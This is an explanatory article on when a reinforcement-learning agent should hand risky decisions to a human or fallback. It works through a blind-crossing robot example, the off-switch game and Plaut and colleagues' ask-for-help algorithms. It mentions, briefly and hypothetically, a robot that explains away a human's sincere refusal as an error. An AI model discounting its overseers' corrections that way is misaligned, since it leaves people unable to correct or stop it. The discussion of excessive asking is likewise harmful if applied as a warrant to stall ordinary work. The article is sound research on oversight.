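# Deferring on irreducible high-stakes risk in safe reinforcement learning

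## Risk that neither the agent nor the human can reduce

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do serious harm during or after learning, such as vehicles, surgical robots and delivery machines. A common safeguard is deferral, in which the agent hands control of a dangerous decision to a human supervisor or to a simple backup behaviour such as braking to a stop. Most of the case for deferral rests on the supervisor knowing something the agent does not. The case is much less obvious when the danger comes from chance and both know the odds, so the supervisor cannot predict the outcome any better than the agent can.

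### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state s (a robot's position and sensor readings, say) and takes an action a. It then receives a numerical reward r and moves to a new state s′. In the standard form, which *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows, the function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely. It gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The process is called Markov because, once the current state and action are given, these probabilities don't depend on what happened earlier. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state.

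The return is the total reward that the agent collects over a run. Many formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, though tasks with a definite end can set γ to 1. Because chance can affect every step, the same policy can earn different returns from the same starting state. The return is therefore a random variable, as *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) defines it. Learning usually aims for a policy with the highest expected return, which is an average over the possible returns. Distributional reinforcement learning, the subject of *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026), models the full distribution of returns instead. Assessing the risk of rare disasters requires that distribution, because measures of tail risk such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) depend only on the worst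 share of outcomes.

### A robot at a blind crossing

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a road where a high wall hides the oncoming traffic. It can cross immediately or take a slower, perfectly safe detour.

| Action | What happens | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | The robot gets over safely | 0.99 | +10 |
| Cross | A car hits the robot | 0.01 | −500 |
| Detour | The robot arrives late | 1 | +2 |

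The expected return of crossing is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9, against 2 for the detour. An agent that maximises expected return therefore crosses every time and gains an average of 2.9 points over the detour. The robot, its operator and its owner all know these odds. A crash loses 500 points, and the robot then continues its deliveries.

Whether such a crash is a catastrophe depends on what counts as repair. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses the word for any kind of irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later. Nearly all of learning theory, however, assumes that the agent can try everything and recover from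 its errors, either because someone resets it at intervals or because every state stays reachable from every other.

The crossing falls somewhere in between. The loss of 500 points is finite, and fifty safe crossings at +10 each would offset it, but they would not undo any of the actual harm. Someone chose −500 to represent that harm, and the calculation assumes that the figure is right.

### Chance to one observer, fact to another

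Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, follows the usual practice of defining aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for someone who knows the true probabilities exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities, and it should shrink as data come in. A robot that had made only twenty crossings might not know whether the crash rate was 1 per cent or 5 per cent. That doubt is reducible because enough traffic records would settle it. The robot in the example already knows the rate, so even with ten thousand more records it would still face a 1 per cent chance of a crash on this crossing.

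A person on the far pavement with a clear view round the wall can see whether a car is coming, so the robot's 1 per cent doesn't apply to them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes the same point with a coin in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He asks people for their probability of heads, and they answer "50–50". Then he flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate before repeating their answer, although the coin has landed and the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance. He is careful to ask for "your" probability, never "the" probability. The 1 per cent is likewise the robot's own probability, based on what it can see.

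If that person tells the robot whether a car is coming, it can cross when the road is clear and detour when it isn't. Its expected return is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92, which is 5.02 more than the 4.9 from crossing blind. The risk at the wall is reducible only if the robot can reach someone who can see the road.

The source of the information matters more than its quantity. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a learner can collect data from two places. Each observation at the first place is a fair coin flip independent of J, while each observation at the second equals J. The learner must predict what it would see at the second place, but all its data come from the first. Its uncertainty remains exactly one bit even after a billion observations, and then a single observation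 from the second place removes it. If observations at the second place are noisy, the learner needs several, and the remaining uncertainty falls geometrically with their number, while more data from the first place still contribute nothing.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty itself and the ways the learner can gather data. For example, a robot's own logs cannot reduce its uncertainty about what is behind a wall if they only contain data from the other side.

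*JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty, and a camera on a pole would do that for the robot here. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), points out that extra dimensions in the data generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. With the camera, the robot would face less risk from chance but would have to learn to interpret the images.

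Asking a person doesn't help if that person lacks the missing information. For agents built on language models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against asking users for facts they may not know, since these questions use up the interaction budget without resolving anything. Similarly, a robot gains nothing by asking a remote operator what is behind a wall if the operator sees only the robot's own video feed.

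Whether a risk can be reduced also depends on time. If the only person with a view of the road is two minutes away, the robot can't reduce the risk until those two minutes have passed. It could also wait for the hidden car to drive past, but it would learn only about that car, and the next one would be hidden too.

### The objection that the label marks where modelling stopped

One objection is that if the same car is chance to one party and fact to another, "irreducible" seems to describe only how much effort the engineer will make to reduce the uncertainty, and a careless company could call any danger irreducible to avoid paying for a camera. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) comes close to saying this in its definitions, which were written for structural engineers. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more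 data or a refined model, and aleatory if the modeller does not foresee one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that even a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail.

Some engineers hold that aleatory uncertainty does not depend on the observer. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a property of the structure under study, such as the variability of its materials or loads, which no amount of data changes. Epistemic uncertainty, in contrast, belongs to the observer. This view fits the flow of traffic past the wall, which varies from minute to minute whoever is counting, but it fits a particular car badly, because that car is already on the road and merely out of sight. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* separates practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, from fundamental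 irreducibility, which is part of the underlying theory. Uncertainty about a car behind a wall is plainly irreducible only in the practical sense, although fundamental physics may contain uncertainty of the other kind.

The objection is right about what the label is, but wrong to treat the stopping point as arbitrary, because a decision has a deadline. The robot must cross or turn away within a short time, using the sensors it carries and the people it can reach. A mirror on the opposite wall would give it more information, which is a good reason to install one later, but that doesn't help with the current decision. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to chatbots. On this account, a chatbot's uncertainty is reducible while it keeps asking follow-up questions, becomes irreducible when it stops,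 and becomes reducible again if it finds another question to ask.

A precise version of the reply comes from *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). It measures uncertainty by h, the expected loss of the best available action under one's present beliefs. The expected reduction from m further observations is then

expected reduction = h(now) − average of h(after m observations).

The value depends on the loss function, how the learner updates its beliefs, and the policy for gathering data. Splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts means letting the amount of data, m, go to infinity. The paper advises practitioners to put less weight on that split because nobody has infinite data. The reduction in uncertainty from a finite m is more useful.

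At the crossing, let the loss be the negative of the return. Then h is −4.9 now and −9.92 on average after one look from the far pavement, so the expected reduction is the 5.02 points found earlier. The expected reduction is zero for any number of looks from the robot's side of the wall. On this reading, a risk is irreducible if no observation available before the deadline would improve the decision, which someone can check. If waiting for the observer lowers the return by more than 5.02 points, the robot does better to treat the car as chance even though the information exists.

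In deferral, irreducible risk is the chance of a bad outcome that neither the agent nor the available human can lower by learning more before the decision. Much of the literature calls this aleatoric risk, although Young would classify the hidden car as epistemic uncertainty that only a new source of data can remove. The definition used here includes dice rolls, and also the car when neither the agent nor the available human can see it. Separately, a learned agent may be unable to tell from its own calculations which kind of risk it faces, and methods that divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts often fail to distinguish them.

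### Handing over on equal information

An agent that defers gives up the decision. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* contrasts this with clarification, in which the agent asks for information and keeps control. An agent can defer to a mentor or to a fallback policy. A mentor is a human or expert policy that can tell the agent what to do or act in its place, like the backup driver in an autonomous car. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses "mentor" rather than "expert" because its results do not require the mentor to be near optimal, and Plaut and colleagues also allow a suboptimal mentor. A fallback policy is a simple, trusted behaviour that takes over from the agent. For the robot, it could be a rule that always takes the detour.

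The principal is the person or body that the agent acts for and that has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. The mentor and the principal can be different people. For example, a night-shift operator may know how to steer a robot but have no authority to decide, on behalf of the company that owns it, how bad a crash would be.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out an exact rule from research on "learning to defer" for when control should pass to the mentor in prediction tasks. Let x be what the machine observes. If every error counts the same, the machine should defer exactly when the human's probability of being right, given x, is greater than the probability of the most likely answer, given x. If the human also sees only x, their chance of being right is a weighted average of the probabilities of the possible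 answers, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Such a human can at best match a machine that knows the true probabilities.

At the wall, the robot predicts "no car" and is right 99 times in 100. An operator who has the same video feed and always answers "no car" is right just as often. An operator who answers "car" at random one time in a hundred is right with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02 per cent. To beat the robot, the operator needs information that the robot lacks, which Nalisnick and colleagues identify as the way a human can outdo the best possible predictor.

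The robot may have reason to hand over the decision even when the human faces the same odds. The rule for prediction tasks gives no such reason because it counts every error alike, but the errors at the crossing differ greatly in size. Taking the detour when the road is empty scores 8 points less than crossing would have, while crossing into a car scores 502 points less than the detour would have. The robot and the operator can agree on the forecast and still disagree about whether an average gain of 2.9 points is worth a 1 per cent chance of losing 500.

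## What handing over control can achieve when nobody knows more

Handing control to someone who faces the same odds can only change whether the robot crosses. It cannot make a crash less likely on any given crossing. The value of that change in whether the robot crosses depends on how the human differs from the robot. The off-switch game is the usual starting point for measuring this value. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a robot has reason to let a human switch it off.

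### The off-switch game

The robot moves first. It can act at once, which gives the human some utility U, switch itself off, which gives 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U, which only the human knows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this by having Nature draw U from a probability distribution before play begins.

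A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. A robot that decides alone can only compare the average of U with 0. The difference is

gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could fall on either side of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the human's decision tells the robot whether U is positive or negative.

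*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot assistant is unsure whether Alice would like an expensive hotel, and her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and her average utility in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

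At the blind crossing, the detour takes the place of switching off, so U is the return from crossing minus the detour's return of 2. U is +8 with probability 0.99 and −502 with probability 0.01, which averages 2.9. A human who can see the road stops the robot in the one case in a hundred when a car is coming. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 more than the detour and 7.92 − 2.9 = 5.02 more than crossing blind, the same gain as with the person on the far pavement.

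### When the human has nothing to add

Suppose the human also doesn't know whether U is +8 or −502 this time, only that it averages 2.9, and the robot knows this. A human who maximises expected return lets the robot cross, which it would have done anyway. Both terms of the formula are then 2.9, so the gain from deferring is zero.

The same reasoning works for any set of options. Let A be the robot's options and B the human's, and let v be the value of an option to the principal, as the human judges it when choosing. Then

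gain from deferring = E[max of v(b) over b in B] − max of E[v(a)] over a in A,

where the average covers whatever the robot does not know about the human's judgement. If the two have the same information and preferences, the robot can work out v for itself and there is nothing to average over. If they also have the same options, the two terms are equal.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related result in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Always deferring is an optimal policy if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, and never deferring is optimal if the human's observations add nothing to the AI's. When both have the same observations, both policies are optimal and so have the same expected payoff. This holds even if neither party knows the full state, so it applies when both are missing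 the same information. The proof assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the human is rational.

Zero is the best case, because a human can also choose badly. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

gain = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

In this formula, U is the value that the human knows, the slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to approve as U rises, and a correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. At the wall, the human and the robot both know only the average, 2.9, so σ is zero and the first term disappears. An operator who stops the robot at random three times in ten would then produce a gain of −2.9 × 0.3 = −0.87.

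Always deferring can be a mistake even when the human knows something the AI doesn't. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. If the AI always waits for approval, they can average at most 1 point, because the AI's knowledge goes unused. They average 1.75 if the AI runs the older type of code immediately, where a mistake does little damage, and waits only with the newer type, which could crash the computer.

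When the human does know more, they can tell the AI what they know instead of taking control. Garber and colleagues show that if the human can pass on everything they observe, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never defers. The person on the far pavement only has to shout "car" or "clear", and the robot can act on that without handing over control.

The table gives the gain at the crossing for several differences between the robot and the human, before any cost of asking.

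| What the human adds | Robot alone | With the human | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| A view of the road | 4.9 | 9.92 | 5.02 |
| The power to halt traffic | 4.9 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge of the principal's risk tolerance | 2 | 3.45 | 1.45 |
| A 10 per cent chance of a view of the road | 4.9 | 5.40 | 0.50 |

### A human with other options

Suppose the operator can't see past the wall but can have the traffic stopped. The robot then crosses safely but late, for a sure return of +6. That is 1.1 more than it expects from crossing blind, although nobody has learned anything about the hidden car. The operator has removed the risk by adding an option the robot lacked.

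The gain depends on what the human can do. The self-driving truck company Aurora says that its remote specialists can give information or advice but cannot drive a truck, in a reply published by US Senator Ed Markey's office in *Company responses to RAO letter*. If a specialist has no better view than the truck and cannot control the traffic, calling one at a blind crossing gains nothing.

A handover can also take options away. Neth points out that a robot that defers has to accept the human's answer. If Alice rejects the hotel, the robot cannot book it anyway, as it could if it had only asked for her opinion. This restriction makes no difference when the human is always right, but it matters a great deal when the human can be wrong or the robot can mishear.

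### A principal whose tolerance the robot does not know

The robot can know the odds exactly without knowing how much risk its principal will accept. Suppose the principal is equally likely to be risk-neutral or cautious. A risk-neutral principal values crossing at 4.9, its expected return, while a cautious one values it at −92, the average return over the worst 5% of outcomes. Both value the detour at 2.

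If the robot can't ask, crossing has an expected value of 0.5 × 4.9 + 0.5 × (−92) = −43.55, so it takes the detour and gets 2. If it can ask, it crosses for the risk-neutral principal and takes the detour for the cautious one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 4.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.45. That is a gain of 1.45 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

The gain from asking depends on how sure the robot is of the principal's attitude to risk. Let p be the probability that the principal is risk-neutral. Crossing loses 94 points if the principal is cautious, and the detour loses only 2.9 if the principal is risk-neutral, so a robot that doesn't ask should cross only if p is above about 97 per cent. Asking gains 2.9p points below that threshold and 94(1 − p) above it. The gain peaks at about 2.8 points at the threshold, where crossing and the detour are equally good in expectation. A robot that is 99.9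 per cent sure the principal is risk-neutral gains less than a tenth of a point by asking.

These sums assume that a point of return matters as much to the cautious principal as to the risk-neutral one. Measuring both valuations in units of return doesn't guarantee this. If the cautious principal's points counted for only a hundredth as much, crossing would be worse than the detour by 0.94 for that principal, not 94. The robot would then cross without asking, and asking would gain only 0.47. The gain is positive on any scale because the two principals want different actions, but its size depends on the scale and determines whether a call is worth making. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a related difficulty, incomparability, which arises when one person has several utility functions that don't reduce to a single ranking.

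The robot may also have the wrong figure for the harm. Crossing has a higher expected return than the detour only if the penalty for a crash is less than 790 points. If the principal would put the harm at −1,000 rather than −500, even a risk-neutral robot should take the detour. This is uncertainty about U in the original sense of the off-switch game, and a human who knows the right figure can correct the robot's without knowing anything about the traffic.

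All of this depends on reliable answers. In a second version of Neth's hotel example, the robot is already 90 per cent sure that Alice will like the hotel, and deferring raises the expected utility only from 40 to 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking. At the crossing, if the robot gets the wrong answer about the principal's tolerance with probability ε, whichever kind of principal it has, deferring is worth 3.45 − 48.45ε. This falls below the detour's 2 once ε passes 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, a robot that must obey the answer averages about 1.03, while one that is free to ignore it would take the detour whatever it heard and get 2.

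That freedom also has a drawback. Neth worries that a robot with strange prior beliefs would explain away a sincere refusal as a mistake, even though the off-switch game was meant to make robots defer without anyone having to get their prior beliefs right. Neth also warns designers that a robot built to be cautious may refuse free information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case also gives extra weight to the chance that the information will mislead it.

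The robot's uncertainty about the principal's risk tolerance shrinks as the principal answers its questions. Once the robot knows that the principal is risk-neutral, p is 1 and it gains nothing by asking again. The car at the next crossing is as unpredictable as before, but the robot already knows which action the principal prefers. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) notes that in the off-switch game, a robot that knows U exactly is indifferent between asking and acting only because asking is free.

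The robot might not need to ask the principal, because it could learn the principal's risk tolerance from a written policy or earlier instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information can weaken the incentive to defer, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition on their result, alongside a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions reflect the true objective. If the tolerance changed with the cargo or the time of day, the robot would have reason to check again, but that reason would still be uncertainty about the principal's tolerance.

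### A risk that someone wrongly called irreducible

The robot may also be wrong that nobody knows more. For example, the remote operator may have access to a street camera that the engineers forgot to list. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator can see the road, asking is worth 0.1 × 5.02, or about 0.5 points, to a risk-neutral robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that even a robot that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a key fact that the human has, and so choose an action the human knows would be disastrous.

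The figure of 0.5 assumes that an operator who can't see the road leaves the decision unchanged. Such an operator may well play safe and order the detour instead. Handing over is then worth 0.1 × 9.92 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.79, which is 2.11 less than crossing blind. It would be better than crossing blind only if the chance that the operator can see the road exceeded about 37 per cent. The robot does better to ask whether the operator can see the road and give up control only if the answer is yes.

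The same 10 per cent chance is worth more to a robot that would otherwise take the detour. Its expected return starts at 2 instead of 4.9, and a clear view would let it cross, so the expected return rises by 0.1 × 7.92, or about 0.8 points.

### Authority and accountability

An agent can have reason to hand over a decision even if the outcome will be no better, for instance because the decision belongs to someone else. Economists who study incomplete contracts use the term residual control rights for the authority to decide whatever a contract leaves open. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) suggests dividing such rights between humans and AI agents. Humans would keep decisions with significant or irreversible safety risks, along with new tasks that call for value judgements. Agents would keep routine decisions with bounded risk, and local decisions that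 they must make very quickly, such as swerving to avoid an obstacle.

The blind crossing fits both lists, because a crash could do irreversible harm, but the decision is local and urgent and depends on what the robot's own sensors can detect. Miehling and colleagues base their division on the different capabilities of humans and agents, so their argument is largely about outcomes.

An argument based only on who has the right to decide would hold even if the operator and the robot always made the same choice. Many companies require staff to get approval for spending above a certain limit. An employee who ignores the limit has done something wrong even if the purchase was a good one. Similarly, a robot that runs a 1 per cent risk of a crash without permission has made a decision that belonged to the operator.

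This argument is sound, but it doesn't justify a handover at every crossing. The company can use its authority in advance by ruling that its robots may cross when the risk of a crash is 1 per cent or less. A robot that crosses under that rule is carrying out the company's decision. For a handover to respect the company's authority, the robot must also call someone who has a say over the company's risks, which a night-shift operator may not have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. Their concern is the toddler's judgement, but the toddler has no authority over the journey either. The company's permission also probably doesn't cover the risk to the driver of the hidden car, whom nobody consulted.

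The principal's authority is a reason to ask when the principal has never ruled on a risk of this kind, even if the robot is confident of the answer. It is harder to settle how much return the robot should give up to respect that authority. If the principal simply likes to make such decisions personally, the return can include a bonus for asking. Someone who treats authority as a strict rule must have the robot defer even when this lowers the return. They would have to accept the loss of 0.87 points under the operator who stops the robot at random, provided that operator is the principal.

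Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision afterwards and answer for the harm, but that person can be whoever approved the rule for crossings. An operator who takes over with the same video feed and a few seconds to choose has no more control over the outcome than the robot had. Blaming the operator for a crash would be unfair and might draw attention away from the people who set the rule. Miehling and colleagues ask how an agent can escalate a decision early enough for a human to interpret the information and act.

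Remote assistance for self-driving vehicles shows how unclear responsibility can become. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven operators of autonomous vehicles and found that the communication delay between vehicles and remote staff varied by company, and that each company apparently set its own safety threshold. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office noted that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle cast doubt on this. Aurora told the office that its system stays in control and follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely. Under that arrangement, the remote specialist can reasonably be held responsible for bad advice, but the company has to answer for the decision to act on it.

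### The case for simply taking the detour

The main objection to deferring on irreducible risk is that a cautious robot can take the safe action itself. If it knows that its principal is cautious, it should take the detour, because an operator with the same tolerance would send it the same way. If it doesn't know the principal's tolerance, it can assume the principal is cautious and still get 2 points. That assumption loses 1.45 points on average compared with asking, so the robot should ask only if the penalty for a call is smaller than that.

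The objection is strong wherever a safe action exists. A robot that has already rolled halfway into the road may have none, since stopping, reversing and going on could all end in a crash. But handing over control solves that problem only if the human can do something the robot can't, and there may be no time to call anyone. The objection is weaker if the robot's estimates of the odds or the harm might be wrong. A robot that wrongly believes a crossing is safe won't take the detour, however cautious it is, so it needs someone who can correct its estimates.

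Calls also use up human attention. If each call subtracts 1 point, asking a human who can halt traffic still gains the robot 0.1 points, and asking one who knows the principal's tolerance gains it 0.45. Asking on a 10 per cent chance of a view loses 0.5, and asking someone who adds nothing loses the full point. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. A call can also go unheeded. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses whether to act or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee, and oversight begins only if the AI asks when the human has chosen to oversee.

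Constant asking can also make decisions worse. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) let a learning agent consult a language model on two simple navigation tasks. Asking at every step did significantly worse than never asking on both tasks, because the model's poor suggestions overrode a policy that was improving. Asking only when the predicted benefit was large enough to justify it beat never asking on one task and made no clear difference on the other. The paper starts from the point that uncertainty alone is no reason to ask, since the answer may not change what the agent should do. This applies to human advisers too, although a competent human would probably give better advice than the small models in this experiment.

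Human attention is already scarce. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. If every ride produced a single two-minute request, spread evenly over the week, each agent would get about 34 requests an hour, which would take 68 minutes to handle.

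Requests don't arrive evenly, though. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the outage. But they sometimes ask a human to confirm the choice, a check Waymo had introduced out of caution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving the vehicles more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

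## Asking in order to learn and deferring because of risk

Waymo could reduce its vehicles' requests about dark traffic lights because a vehicle can learn how to respond to one. A delivery robot new to the blind crossing might likewise ask a mentor what to do the first few times, then stop asking once it had learned the answer. But its questions would not make the crossing any safer, because a car would still be coming one time in a hundred.

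An agent makes a learning-driven query when it asks for help because the answer will reduce its uncertainty about what to do. In risk-driven deferral, the agent hands over a decision because the possible outcomes are too bad, whether or not anyone can learn anything. The main theoretical results on asking for help in dangerous environments are about learning-driven queries, and an agent can satisfy the guarantees in these results without ever deferring because of risk.

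### Survival as the objective

Plaut and colleagues set out the learning-driven approach in their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe. In each of T rounds, their agent observes an input x describing its situation and either acts on its own or asks a mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy. When asked, the mentor reveals its action for x, and the agent takes that action.

The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. If a crash at the blind crossing were irreparable, crossing would have a payoff of 0.99 and the detour a payoff of 1. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, so one action with a payoff of 0 makes that chance 0. Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, so a single terrible round hardly changes the average over a million rounds.

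The paper measures the agent against the mentor:

regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs),

with both products taken over the same inputs. The agent has two goals. Its total expected regret should go to zero as T grows, and so should the share of rounds in which it asks.

The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns about danger only from the mentor's choices. A robot that crosses a road safely finds out that no car hit it, but not whether the chance of a crash was 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

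An answer about one input is useful later only if it says something about similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the agent faces input x but copies what the mentor would do at another input x′. The assumption is that

|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where both actions are taken at x and L is a constant. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, borrowing the answer changes the chance of survival by at most 0.02. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the inputs would have to place the two spots far apart.

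### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with local generalization, a small number of questions isn't always enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. This means that in the worst case the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof divides the range of possible inputs into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. An agent therefore has to guess in any section it has never asked about. A wrong guess does less harm in a narrower section, because local generalization prevents the payoff from falling far within a short distance, but narrower sections also mean there are more of them to ask about. The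 number of sections in the proof grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds.

For example, suppose L = 1 and there are 10,000 rounds, 1,000 sections and 100 queries. The queries cover at most a tenth of the sections, and the agent guesses wrongly about half the time in the rest. Each wrong guess reduces its chance of survival by one part in 4,000 on average, so it has about a 32 per cent chance of surviving the run. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, that chance falls to about 1 in 77,000.

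### An algorithm that asks less and less

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules "cross if you can see at least x metres of road" has a VC dimension of 1. Plaut and colleagues require either a finite VC dimension, with inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few points, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that allows an adversary to choose the inputs.

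Their algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and finds the action that policy recommends.
3. It then looks for a similar earlier input on which the mentor took that action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor. If not, it takes the recommended action.

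The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits the damage each time. Suppose a single number describes the input and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each lowering its chance of survival by about 0.0001, so its regret is about 0.01. It asks in about 100,000 rounds, or one in ten, and most of these queries are the random ones in step 1.

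In general, when n numbers describe the input, regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of queries grows roughly like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of rounds with a query falls slowly to zero.

### When actions have lasting effects

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. A delivery robot also has to make deliveries, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

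Without help, such an agent faces the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. When a mentor is available, the paper defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and then follows its own path. An agent that ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven therefore adds to its regret at every later step.

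The proof first converts a standard learning algorithm, which receives the correct answer after every round, into one that receives the answer only when it asks. It then adds the check for unfamiliar states, which gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this property also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This step splits the regret for reward into the part that comes from reaching worse states and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in the states reached. Together they are at most T + 1 times the regret for catastrophe, so if the regret for catastrophe shrinks to zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

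Regret and the number of queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which the paper calls "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The paper also says the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how far apart two states are.

### Bayesian agents with a mentor

Earlier work used Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to each of several models of the world and update the probabilities as data come in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives one reason for such an agent to have a mentor. It proves, under an assumption about the environment, that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment has to keep exploring and will therefore end up destroyed or incapacitated.

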